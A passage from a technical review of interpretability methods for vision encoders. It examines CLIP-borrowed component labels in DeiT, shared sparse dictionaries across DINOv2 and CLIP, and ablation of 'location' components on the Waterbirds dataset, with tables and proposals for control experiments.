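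The true chance level is probably higher, because TextSpan may return certain classes often, whatever the component does. If both procedures drew all their names from the same 100 classes, unrelated lists would match at a rate of 0.10, which is higher than the single map's rate. Balasubramanian and colleagues print the lists for one random component, and all four include "dining table". A better baseline would compare one component's borrowed list with another's reference list, but the paper does not do this.

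The printed lists also include an example of a mismatch. The reference list contains only indoor things, including a wardrobe, a desk, a refrigerator and a bathtub. CompAlign's list has three of the same names. Three more (filing cabinet, bakery, bookstore) fit the theme, but the remaining four are snorkel, red wolf, Norwich terrier and gyromitra, a kind of mushroom. A reader would conclude from the reference list that this component is about interiors, but with only CompAlign's list might be less confident of that, or might look for a theme that also covers snorkels and terriers.

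Snorkel and red wolf also appear on the list from the unpenalised maps, and gyromitra on the list from the single map. Some of the same errors occur with different maps, which suggests that part of the error comes from CLIP. Even a perfect map might not reach a match rate of 1, because CLIP's text vector for "bathtub" may not correspond to the direction that DeiT's classifier uses for bathtubs. One could separate CLIP's error from the maps' error by replacing each text vector with the average of CLIP's image vectors for the class.

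### A slightly better fit, very different names

Between the single map and CompAlign, the cosine distance fell by about a quarter, from 0.23 to 0.17 (40 to 34 degrees), while the match rate more than doubled. The distance depends only on the sum of the mapped contributions, whereas the labels depend on each contribution separately, so the two need not change at the same rate. TextSpan can also amplify small errors, because a slight inaccuracy can change which of several candidates with nearly equal variance comes first. Each choice affects what is left for the next, so one early swap can change the rest of the list. A low cosine distance is therefore poor evidence that the labels are correct.

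The gain from the penalty is less certain than the gain from separate maps. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no error bars. If the average covers all 65 components, it is based on 650 names, and the penalty added about 20 matches. If the names are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.02, so the penalty's 0.03 improvement could be noise. The improvement from using separate maps instead of one is about four times its standard error.

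The drop in cosine distance from 0.18 to 0.17 is also odd. A penalty can't lower the smallest distance achievable on the fitting images, so the drop must have another cause, perhaps the brief training or measuring the distance on other images. Neither number tests the theorem well.

### Near misses and an imperfect reference

The low match rate may understate the quality of the labels, because exact matching counts "bookstore" for "library" as a complete miss, just like "snorkel". If we instead count the labels in the printed example that name indoor things, CompAlign scores six out of ten, the unpenalised maps seven and the single map four. The penalised maps no longer score highest by this count, though it is subjective and covers only one component.

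*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gave partial credit by embedding both names with a text encoder and measuring their cosine similarity. With CLIP's text encoder, the methods that could not choose from the list of ImageNet class names scored between 0.69 and 0.79, a narrow range in which it is hard to tell a near-synonym from a poor label. With an independent sentence encoder, their scores covered a wider range, from 0.28 to 0.53. An independent encoder also avoids using CLIP to score names that CLIP supplied.

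A nearly correct label can be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. "Animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, and every picture of a dog activates it, so "animal" and "dog" each get a perfect score on a measure based on only one of these conditions. Intersection over union, the number of pictures with both the concept and the activation divided by the number with either, gives a perfect score only to "pet". However, the paper's framework requires one activation value per picture and excludes attention heads, whose output is a vector.

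The reference labels are estimates too, and Balasubramanian and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks. TextSpan is as sensitive to near-ties here as it is in CLIP's space. The pool contains only ImageNet's classes, so a head that tracks stripes can be labelled only with the names of striped things. The variance criterion may also produce names that reflect variation the classifier ignores, because adding the same amount to all 1,000 class scores adds variance along the class vectors without changing any prediction. Subtracting the average class vector from each candidate beforehand would prevent this.

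It would therefore help to know how closely the reference lists match when they are computed from different photographs. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports a similar control for ranking the attention heads of a vision-language model. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads, which is the most overlap to expect from any other comparison. Measuring attention from a different source cut the overlap to a median of 49. The same control could be run for DeiT by applying TextSpan to two halves of the photographs. If the two sets of reference lists agreed at a rate of only 0.6, CompAlign's 0.185 would be almost a third of the attainable score, compared with about a fifth if they agreed at 0.95.

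Nobody appears to have repeated the match-rate test since 2024. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reuses the same paper's score for ranking components, but for a different purpose. Two other papers suggest ways to improve the test. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) assigns each CLIP head a single concept and scores how consistently TextSpan's descriptions fit it. Comparing such concepts across the two lists would test whether mapping preserves the theme. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels single neurons and discards labels below a similarity threshold, because not every neuron has a clear label. A threshold would be useful here too, because an average of 0.185 might come from a few components with excellent matches and many with none.

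### Neurons whose class is known

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on a classifier's output neurons, whose correct names are known. The method needs no map between the classifier and CLIP. It runs the same pictures through both, uses CLIP to score every picture against every candidate word, and gives each neuron the word whose scores best fit its activations. On the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, with the 1,000 class names as candidates, it chose the exact name for 95.0% of them.

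That result depended heavily on the matching rule. The successful rule uses only the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most. Plain cosine similarity over all the pictures found the right name for 15.9% of the same neurons. The choice of pictures also mattered, as the successful rule's accuracy fell to 46.2% when the small photographs of CIFAR-100 replaced ImageNet's.

So CLIP can recover exact ImageNet names, and a lack of suitable words is unlikely to be the main reason for DeiT's low match rate. But output neurons are the easiest case, since training pushes each one to respond to a single named class. An attention head in the middle of a network may have no correct name, so the 95% result is weak evidence about labels for such heads.

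### Encoders without a classifier

The comparison covers only DeiT, which was trained on the same 1,000 classes that served as candidate names. DINO and DINOv2 have no classifier of their own because their training doesn't attach class names to directions. It is therefore unknown whether borrowed labels fit their components better or worse than they fit DeiT's.

A head can be added later by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its vectors. *DINO-QPM* (2026) is one adaptation of DINO for classification. A linear head would provide named directions in the encoder's own space, and each component's direct contribution to a class score would be as easy to compute as in DeiT. The match-rate test could then be repeated on DINOv2 without using CLIP for the reference labels.

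But DINOv2's components, unlike DeiT's, developed without a classification head. An added head shows which directions help tell 1,000 classes apart, but the encoder may also represent much that doesn't help with this. The result also depends on how the head was trained. When two directions carry the same information, a classifier can rely on either or split its weights between them, so two equally accurate heads may give the same component different names. Training several heads on different subsets of the photographs would show how much the names vary.

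*DINOv3* (2025) describes training a text encoder on a frozen vision encoder. This extends the vocabulary beyond ImageNet, but the words then depend on captions again, including any correlations in them. For the "water" unit, it would be simpler to train a classifier on photographs that annotators have marked as containing water or not, including birds on land and lakes without birds, and compare the classifier's direction with the unit's.

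## Shared sparse dictionaries: borrowing a label from a matched feature

Annotating photographs for every concept is expensive, and a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of units to label. Another way to label them is to train one sparse dictionary on several encoders at once, so that unit 512 in DINOv2 and unit 512 in a text-aligned model are meant to represent the same concept. Researchers can then label the text-aligned model's unit, for instance from the captions that activate it most, and give DINOv2's unit the same label.

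A label borrowed through a shared sparse dictionary depends entirely on the match between units. At least three groups have built such dictionaries with DINOv2 among the encoders. They built them to compare models, so they measured how well the units match but not whether a transferred label is correct.

### Three ways to tie units together

The first dictionary comes from Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. It has 6,144 units and covers DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier and SigLIP, a text-aligned model similar to CLIP. Each model i has its own encoder Eᵢ, which turns an activation vector xᵢ into a sparse code, and its own decoder Dᵢ. At every training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its vectors, and reconstructs all three models' vectors from that one code. The loss is

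Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ))‖

A code from DINOv2 must therefore contain the information SigLIP's decoder needs. This makes it more likely that the same unit represents the same thing in both models, but doesn't guarantee it.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces different models to select the same dictionary units for each photograph. Its dictionary has 8,192 units, covers DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, and is trained on captioned photographs from the Open Images collection. For each photograph, all three encoders compute a score for every unit. SPARC adds up the three scores, selects the 64 units with the highest totals, and sets all the others to zero in all three codes. Each model keeps its own values for the selected units, except that negative values become zero. The loss adds the error of reconstructing each model's activations from its own code to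 the error of reconstructing them from the other models' codes.

In 2026 came the Coupled SAE, or CoSAE, from Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. It adds two penalties to the usual reconstruction loss:

- translation: ‖Dⱼ(Eᵢ(xᵢ)) − xⱼ‖²
- concept consistency: ‖Eᵢ(xᵢ) − Eⱼ(xⱼ)‖²

The translation penalty is low when one model's code reconstructs the other model's vector, and the consistency penalty is low when the two codes match unit by unit. Other terms compare only the overall distributions of vectors and codes, so most of the training data does not need to be paired.

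### Good translation with mismatched units

Borrowing a label requires consistency, which translation does not guarantee. Suppose DINOv2's encoder represents "water" with unit 5 and CLIP's encoder represents it with unit 90. If both decoders store their own water direction in both units, either code reconstructs either model perfectly. But unit 5 fires only for DINOv2, and unit 90 only for CLIP. Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training can get stuck in this state when each model learns the same feature separately at a different index.

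They trained versions of CoSAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier to see whether this happens in practice. The translation score averages several tests of how well one model's code works in another's vector space. For the consistency score, they fitted a classifier on a few units in one model and applied it, with the same unit numbers and weights, to another model's codes. They also tested whether removing units has the same effect in both models.

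| Training | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With translation penalty | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With consistency penalty | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| With both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| All terms, 1 in 100 images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |

The Universal SAE translates as well as CoSAE, but its units match much less well. A good cross-reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for a label on any one unit.

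Dhimoila et al. tested whether people can see the matches by asking eight colleagues and relatives to make 2,063 choices. Each time, the participant saw the top-activating images of a unit in one model and two sets from another model, one from the unit with the same number and one from a random unit. Participants chose the matching unit 66.5% of the time when the classifier test had found a good match, 58.6% when the unit was good in one model but the transfer failed, and 51.7% for dictionaries trained without any alignment. The classifier score therefore reflects some similarity that people can see. However, a random unit is easy to reject, and people still chose it in a third of the trials with the best matches. Results also varied greatly from unit to unit.

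### Measuring agreement

Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures based on firing, counting a unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold. Firing entropy compares how often unit k fires in each of the three models. If pᵢ is model i's share of the unit's firings, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 3, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the unit fires equally often in all three. More than 1,000 units reached this maximum. However, the measure ignores which images make the unit fire, so a unit that fires on 1,000 pictures of snow in DINOv2 and on 1,000 entirely different pictures in SigLIP can also score 1.

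The co-fire proportion, the share of a unit's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both of the others, is more informative. The overall figure was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the classifier, and only about the first hundred units exceeded 0.5. So when a unit fires in DINOv2, it usually doesn't fire in at least one of the other two models. The relevant figure for borrowing words from SigLIP is the co-fire proportion for DINOv2 and SigLIP alone, which would be at least as high.

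Thasarathan and colleagues also found that units which often fire together contribute most to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.89 among units with at least 1,000 joint firings. They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure importance. They use a unit's average activation, and a unit that fires often tends to have both a higher average and more joint firings.

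Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared labels instead of firings. For each unit and model, they took the 50 test images with the highest activations and counted how often each of the annotators' labels appeared. If a and b are a label's counts for two models, the generalized Jaccard similarity is Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b), summed over all labels. It is 1 when the counts are identical and 0 when the two sets of images have no labels in common.

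| Dictionary | Selection of active units | Cross-reconstruction in the loss | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Shared | Yes | 0.80 |
| Variant | Shared | No | 0.73 |
| Variant | Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Variant | Separate | No | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | Separate | Yes | 0.22 |

In the fourth row, unit numbers don't correspond across models, so 0.17 is roughly what unrelated units score. The Universal SAE scores barely above that, but the comparison may be unfair. In SPARC's experiments, it explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors from DINOv2's own code, while Thasarathan and colleagues report 77% for their dictionary on ImageNet. The two experiments used different photographs and different vectors (whole images in SPARC, image patches in the original), but the low figure suggests that SPARC's Universal SAE trained badly.

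SPARC's cross-reconstruction is much better. CLIP's image code explains 56% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors and CLIP's text code explains 41%, compared with 69% for DINOv2's own code.

### Agreement that the training builds in

Most of SPARC's 0.80 comes from the shared selection, which raises the similarity from 0.17 to 0.73 without any cross-reconstruction in the loss. Shared selection also lets the caption influence which units count as active in DINOv2, a model trained without captions. Suppose a unit scores 0.2 in DINOv2 and 3 in CLIP's image encoder for a photograph, and 4 in CLIP's text encoder for the caption. The total of 7.2 may put the unit among the top 64, and it then counts as active in DINOv2 too, although its DINOv2 score alone would probably have been too low.

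Dhimoila and colleagues tested how much such pooling can hide, using crosscoders, an earlier method that adds the encoders' outputs into one common code. The consistency score was 0.794 with the common code but fell to 0.000 when they computed each model's code from its own encoder. The same test could be applied to SPARC by letting DINOv2 select its 64 units by itself and then recomputing the Jaccard similarity.

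A shared selection also cannot represent a feature as belonging to only one model. In SPARC, every unit is active somewhere in all three models or in none. Yet Thasarathan and colleagues found units that fire only in DINOv2, including units for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. If a SPARC unit learned the perspective feature, its partner in CLIP would have to be active on something too, and DINOv2's unit would be labeled with whatever that was. With the Universal SAE, one would notice that the unit has no partner.

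However, in a synthetic test, training for agreement did not create agreement where there was none. Dhimoila and colleagues constructed data with two views of each example, which either shared some hidden factors or had only separate ones. When the views shared none, CoSAE's full training produced no units that correlated significantly between the views, and it still recovered 99.7% of the separate factors. But those factors were statistically independent, so the experiment did not cover separate factors that tend to occur together, as they usually do in photographs.

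Joint training adjusts DINOv2's encoder so that unit k fires when its partner in CLIP does. Agreement between the two units, even on held-out images, therefore supports the claim that the concept can be decoded from DINOv2, but not that DINOv2 represents it as a separate feature.

A dictionary trained on DINOv2 alone is better evidence for that, because nothing in its training favours CLIP's concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each of their three models and paired its units one-to-one with those of the universal dictionary, using the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. In DINOv2, 26% of the universal units had a partner with a similarity above 0.5, compared with 23% in SigLIP, 38% in the classifier and none for random vectors. Among the 1,000 units that fire together most, the average similarity in DINOv2 was 0.65. So the most widely shared units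 are the most likely to exist in DINOv2 without joint training, although a similarity of 0.65 means the paired vectors are still about 50 degrees apart.

The remaining units may be products of joint training, or the independent dictionary may have missed them. Training two dictionaries on DINOv2 from different random starts would help to decide between these explanations, as a repeat would help with DeiT's reference lists. A stronger test of a borrowed label would be to train separate dictionaries on DINOv2 and CLIP, pair their units by activation on one set of photographs, and measure agreement on another. Any agreement would then come from the encoders and the photographs, since no training loss depended on it.

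### Snow and skis

Independent training would not solve the problem of concepts that occur together. Suppose unit k fires on snow in DINOv2 and on skis in CLIP, and a test set of 10,000 photographs has the following composition.

| Photographs | Number | Unit k in DINOv2 | Unit k in CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and skis | 450 | fires | fires |
| Snow, no skis | 50 | fires | silent |
| Skis, no snow | 50 | silent | fires |
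| Neither | 9,450 | silent | silent |

Both units fire 500 times, so the firing entropy (for two models) is 1. The co-fire proportion is 450/500, or 0.90, far above the average in the Universal SAE. The correlation is 0.89, so either unit predicts 80% of the variance in the other. If both units respond most strongly to crowded ski slopes, their top 50 images will also have nearly the same labels. This is an excellent match by every measure above, so DINOv2's snow unit gets the label "ski".

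Only 100 of the 10,000 photographs show the error. These include a snowed-in street, a husky in the snow, and skis in a shop or on a car roof in summer. If the test used 100 photographs from each row of the table, the correlation would be zero. Photographs of white sand and white walls are also worth including, since DINOv2's unit may respond to bright, even surfaces rather than to snow.

Joint training corrects the mismatch only if DINOv2 represents skis separately from snow, because the loss can then move DINOv2's unit towards skis. Otherwise the mismatch remains because of the same omitted-variable bias as in the waterbird example.

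The Universal SAE has some protection against confusing skis with snow because it encodes each image patch separately, and skis and plain snow mostly appear in different patches. The protection is incomplete because a transformer's patch vectors also carry information about their surroundings. Thasarathan and colleagues' "brown grass" unit fires on grass in their heatmaps, but when they generated an image for each model to activate the unit as strongly as possible, some models' images contained birds. Testing these models on photographs of dry grass without birds and of birds against the sky would show how much grass and birds each contribute to the unit's activation.

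SPARC shows a similar confusion on real photographs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the overlap between a text query's code and DINOv2's code to highlight the matching part of a picture. The query "Grass" mainly highlighted the dog standing on the grass, and "Rocks" mainly highlighted the animals in front of the rocks. In a bedroom, "Wall", "Lamps" and "Pillows" all highlighted the bed. CLIP's own similarity matched the named objects much better in these pictures. SPARC trains on vectors of whole images and whole captions, so nothing in its loss separates a dog from the grass under it when the two usually appear together. However, these heatmaps combine many units, and an error in the highlighting method could produce the same result.

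Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the annotators' labels to name single units. They named a unit after the most common class in its top 50 images if that class appeared in more than 30% of them. More than 500 units were named "person" and nearly 300 "car", but some of these units were active on images that contained neither people nor cars. With a 30% threshold, a unit that responds to pavements could easily be named "person".

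### Zero-shot classification with CoSAE

Dhimoila and colleagues also used captioned photographs from the web to train CoSAE on DINOv2 and a text encoder that had never been trained with images. To classify an ImageNet photograph, they encoded its DINOv2 vector into the sparse code, decoded that into the text encoder's space, and chose the nearest class name. The accuracy matched what Maniparambil and colleagues reported in 2025 for dense networks that map between such encoders, so a sparse code can carry enough information from DINOv2 to text for this task.

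This is a test of translation, and the "water" units 5 and 90 above would pass it. The decoder also adds up a few dozen active units for each photograph, so a mislabelled unit can go unnoticed as long as the sum is closest to the right class name. Individual units could be tested by setting each one to zero before decoding and recording which classes lose accuracy. If a unit stands for snow, removing it should affect ImageNet's classes for skis, alps, snowploughs and dogsleds, but if it stands for skis, removing it should mainly affect the skis class. This would still only test the unit's role in the path to text, not its role in DINOv2's own readouts.

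### Removing matched units

None of the three works seems to include an experiment that ablates or steers a single named unit in DINOv2 to test its name. The closest is CoSAE's consistency score, which is partly based on ablation. In one test, Dhimoila and colleagues found the units that a classifier in one model uses for facial attributes. They set the units with the same numbers to zero in another model and checked whether the attributes became unreadable there while ImageNet classes stayed readable. On a scale where 1 means complete and perfectly selective removal, CoSAE with 1% of its images paired scored 0.931, while training with the translation penalty alone scored 0.241. A similar test with groups of ten ImageNet classes gave 0.737 and 0.221, respectively.

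This is good evidence that groups of units correspond across models. But the scores are averaged over all pairs of the three encoders, so they don't show how well DINOv2 did on its own. A classifier also chose which groups of units to remove, rather than the units being selected by their names. A snow unit paired with a ski unit could also pass the test, since removing either would make most skiing photographs harder to classify.

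In the constructed data, where the true factors are known, intervening on a factor showed less agreement between the views than the correlations had suggested. Dhimoila and colleagues shifted one view along a shared factor, encoded the result, and decoded the change into the other view. After full training, at least 95% of the shared factors had matching units, but the decoded change had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.4 with the correct direction. Two units can therefore match closely in when they signal a factor, even though changing that factor in one view produces a largely different change in the other.

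## Waterbirds: removing the components labelled "location"

If some components of a vision encoder supply information about places, removing them should change the behavior of a classifier that relies on places. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this in six encoders, including DINO and DINOv2. They used CLIP to find ten components for "location" in each encoder, removed those components' contributions from the encoder's own representation, and measured how accurately a readout still separated waterbirds from landbirds.

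### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that rely on the background instead of the bird. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl such as pelicans, gulls and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

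Each image in Waterbirds shows a waterbird or a landbird on a background of water or land, which makes four groups. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on pictures like those in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses this measure because a high average can hide a model that fails when the mix of groups changes.

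Balasubramanian and colleagues made their own version of the dataset and discarded background scenes that already contained birds, so their accuracies are not strictly comparable with those in other papers.

### From seven place names to ten components

As in the comparison of class names, cᵢ is component i's contribution to the encoder's final vector, and fᵢ maps it into CLIP's space. To score the components, Balasubramanian and colleagues described each feature with a few phrases. For "location", they chose "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They encoded these with CLIP's text encoder and orthogonalised the vectors, so that no direction repeats what another already covers. If b₁ to b_k are the resulting directions, component i's score for feature p is

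s(i, p) = (1/k) Σⱼ corr[ bⱼ·fᵢ(cᵢ), bⱼ·Σₘ fₘ(cₘ) ]

with the correlations taken over ImageNet's validation photographs. A component scores highly if its mapped contribution points towards "sea", say, in the same photographs as the whole mapped representation does.

The score doesn't depend on the size of a component's contribution. A component that contributes a hundredth as much as another but rises and falls with it gets the same score, although removing it would change almost nothing. The score also compares each component with a sum that includes it. If 65 components of equal variance were independent, each would have a correlation of 1/√65, or about 0.12, with their sum.

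Some components score highly for many features at once. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore ranked components by the smallest gap between the wanted feature p and any other feature p′:

min over p′ of [ s(i, p) − s(i, p′) ]

For Waterbirds, they wanted components for "location" but not for "bird", so they ranked components by the gap between the two scores. A component that scores 0.8 for location and 0.7 for bird has a gap of only 0.1, so it ranks below one that scores 0.5 and 0.1. They took the ten highest-ranked components in each encoder. The scores came from ImageNet photographs, so their choice was a prediction about a different dataset.

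### Replacing a contribution with its average

Let S be the ten chosen components and c̄ᵢ the average contribution of component i over the Waterbirds pictures. Mean ablation turns the vector z(x) of picture x into

z′(x) = z(x) − Σ_{i∈S} [ cᵢ(x) − c̄ᵢ ]

Mean ablation removes what the components contribute about the particular picture but keeps their average. The simpler zero ablation removes both, as the formulas in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) show. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), using the mean reduces the risk of activations that the network would never produce in normal operation. With a linear classifier, mean ablation also leaves the average score over the dataset unchanged, whereas zero ablation can shift every picture's score towards "waterbird". Such a shift raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other, regardless of what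 the components represent.

The formula, like the decomposition, covers only direct contributions, so any information about the background that the ten components pass to later layers remains in z′.

Balasubramanian and colleagues do not name the classifier that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, which makes the result harder to interpret. A classifier trained on Waterbirds would have learned to use the background, because the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. If the researchers instead compared mapped vectors with CLIP's text vectors, CLIP would also have been part of the readout. The choice of classifier can matter a lot. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Group DRO, a training method that aims to protect the worst group, did far worse on Waterbirds when the training set contained no birds on the wrong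 background.

### What changed in the six encoders

Worst-group accuracy and average accuracy over the four groups both rose in all six encoders. The last column, calculated from the group accuracies, is accuracy on the matched groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) minus accuracy on the mismatched groups. This difference measures how much the readout depends on the background.

| Encoder | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Matched minus mismatched |
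|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.733 → 0.815 | 0.874 → 0.913 | 0.228 → 0.125 |
| CLIP | 0.507 → 0.744 | 0.727 → 0.790 | 0.414 → 0.091 |
| DINO | 0.800 → 0.911 | 0.900 → 0.938 | 0.168 → 0.023 |
| DINOv2 | 0.967 → 0.978 | 0.983 → 0.986 | 0.028 → 0.014 |
| Swin | 0.834 → 0.871 | 0.927 → 0.944 | 0.128 → 0.095 |
| MaxViT | 0.777 → 0.814 | 0.875 → 0.887 | 0.178 → 0.129 |

The accuracies for the separate groups are more informative than either summary:

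| Encoder | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.985 → 0.971 | 0.733 → 0.815 | 0.787 → 0.886 | 0.991 → 0.980 |
| CLIP | 0.920 → 0.814 | 0.507 → 0.746 | 0.534 → 0.744 | 0.948 → 0.857 |
| DINO | 0.985 → 0.944 | 0.800 → 0.911 | 0.832 → 0.943 | 0.982 → 0.956 |
| DINOv2 | 0.994 → 0.989 | 0.967 → 0.981 | 0.971 → 0.978 | 1.000 → 0.997 |
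| Swin | 0.989 → 0.989 | 0.834 → 0.871 | 0.893 → 0.923 | 0.994 → 0.994 |
| MaxViT | 0.959 → 0.942 | 0.796 → 0.814 | 0.777 → 0.832 | 0.970 → 0.961 |

All twelve accuracies for mismatched birds rose. Of the twelve for matched birds, ten fell and two (both in Swin) stayed the same. Removing information about the background should produce this pattern, because the background helps the classifier when it matches the bird and misleads it when it doesn't. If the ablation had simply made the vectors better for classifying birds, accuracy should also have risen for the matched groups, at least where it could still rise.

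DINOv2 already classified 96.7% of its worst group correctly, so it had very little room to improve. The ablation added 1.1 percentage points, which would be about seven pictures in a group of 600. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no error bars, so this change is weak evidence by itself, even though all four groups moved in the expected direction. DINO, which also learned without captions, is a much better test. Its error rate on the worst group fell from 20.0% to 8.9%, and the difference between matched and mismatched groups almost disappeared.

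MaxViT's worst group was landbirds on water before the ablation and waterbirds on land afterwards, so the 3.7-point rise in its worst-group accuracy compares two different groups. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points for landbirds on water and 1.8 points for waterbirds on land. Removing ten components may have had a smaller effect in Swin and MaxViT partly because ten is a smaller share of their components. Balasubramanian and colleagues split Swin into 134 components and MaxViT into 156, but DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 into 65 each.

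So labels chosen through CLIP correctly predicted which direction a readout would move after an intervention on the target encoder. Zero-shot accuracy and class-name matching don't provide this evidence, because neither involves changing the encoder's representation.

The evidence is for the ten components as a group, so the table could look much the same if only six of them represented the background and the other four had the wrong label. It also doesn't establish that "location" is the right label. Oceans and forests also differ in colour and texture, so removing components for "blue" and "green" might have had a similar effect. Since the pictures in Waterbirds are composites, one could test this by pasting the same bird onto a blue lake, a grey lake and a green forest, and measuring which changes affect the ten components' contributions.

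### Removing random components

Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test whether removing any ten components would have had the same effect, but the earlier work they built on includes such a comparison for CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's descriptions of each CLIP head, marked by hand the heads that seemed to represent locations, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions on Waterbirds. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best of the five results. The table gives worst-group accuracy before ablation, in per cent, and the change in percentage points after each kind of ablation.

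| CLIP model | Before ablation | Change with "location" heads removed | Change with best of five random sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | +6.1 | −0.2 |

In all three models, removing the location heads worked better than removing any of five random sets. If the labels were worthless and the sets equally large, this would happen one time in six in a single model and one time in 216 in three independent models. The three models share a design and much of their training data, so they are not fully independent, but the labels probably did help.

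However, random removal also helped a lot in two models. Removing the best random set gave 56% of the labelled heads' gain in ViT-B/16 and 40% in ViT-L/14. In ViT-B/16, this added 6.7 points, more than removing the location components added in DINOv2, Swin or MaxViT, and not much less than the 8.2 points in DeiT. Those four encoders started from higher accuracies and so had less to gain, but without random removals in them for comparison, it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from the label.

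Random removal weakens the evidence about both the bird and the background. If it weakened both equally, a linear classifier would make almost the same decisions as before. The gain must therefore come from sets that happened to contain more background than bird, and choosing the best of five makes picking such a set more likely. The average and spread of results over many random sets would be a fairer standard.

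Later work on CLIP also shows that an improvement after removing components does not confirm their labels. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) searched for heads that harm performance, without naming what they represent, and suppressing them improved retrieval. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed heads that make a model vulnerable to misleading text in pictures, then compared this with removing equally many random heads from the same layers. The test had 3,166 multiple-choice examples in easy, medium and hard versions. On the easy and medium versions, the two removals differed by at most five correct answers. On the hard version, removing the chosen heads gave 28 more correct answers than removing random ones, though each version used only one random draw.

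The random sets should have the same number of components as the location set, come from the same layers, and contribute about as much to the final vector. They should also score equally low for "bird", because the location components were selected to be unimportant for birds. Removing any such set might improve the balance between bird and background, whether or not it had anything to do with location.

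Random sets can also be matched by how much their removal lowers accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), removing the heads of interest lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, so the comparison used random sets from similar layers whose removal lowered it by 3.8 points on average. In DINO, removing the location components lowered accuracy by 4.1 and 2.6 points on the two matched groups and raised it by 11.1 points on each mismatched group. Removing random sets that lower accuracy as much on the matched groups would show whether the gain on the mismatched groups is unusually large for that loss.

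Ablating components with an unrelated label would test whether the label "location" matters. Balasubramanian and colleagues already had phrases for "person" and "fabric", and could have ablated the ten components that score highest for each of these but not for "bird". If the "fabric" components had produced the same gains, the label "location" would have added nothing. "Colour" would be a harder comparison, for the reason given above. The decomposition already supplies every component's contribution, so each test only requires adding up the vectors again, and testing a thousand random sets would be feasible.

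Another check is to classify the background instead of the bird. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) did this on Waterbirds and distinguished heads that represent the background from heads that represent the association between background and bird class. Removing the first kind made the background much harder to classify, while removing the second kind had a much smaller effect. Removing either kind could improve worst-group accuracy, but only the first kind should be labelled "location". After ablating the ten components in DINO, one could train a classifier to tell water from land and see whether its accuracy drops more than it does after ablating other sets of ten.

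Nobody appears to have run the random or the unrelated-label comparison on DINO, DINOv2 or the three supervised encoders.

### Why no effect would not refute a label

If the ablation had changed nothing, the label "location" could be wrong, or it could be right but the readout might not use the background. In DINOv2, the readout might also use the background so little that there are hardly any errors to correct. Another possibility is that other components carry the same information and could still mislead the classifier after the ablation.

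Redundancy can hide the effect of components when they are removed one at a time. Suppose the bird's evidence adds 2 to the score for the correct class, and four background components each subtract 0.9 when the background is misleading. The total is 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, so the answer is wrong. Removing any one of the four raises the total to −0.7, which still gives the wrong answer, so four separate ablations would each leave accuracy unchanged. Removing two at once would raise the total to 0.2 and correct the answer.

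The effect here appears in the score but not in accuracy, so it is worth recording both. With a linear readout, removing only direct contributions changes the score by exactly the amount they supplied, however many other components carry the same information. But if one removes a component while the encoder runs, later layers can compensate, and even the score may barely change.

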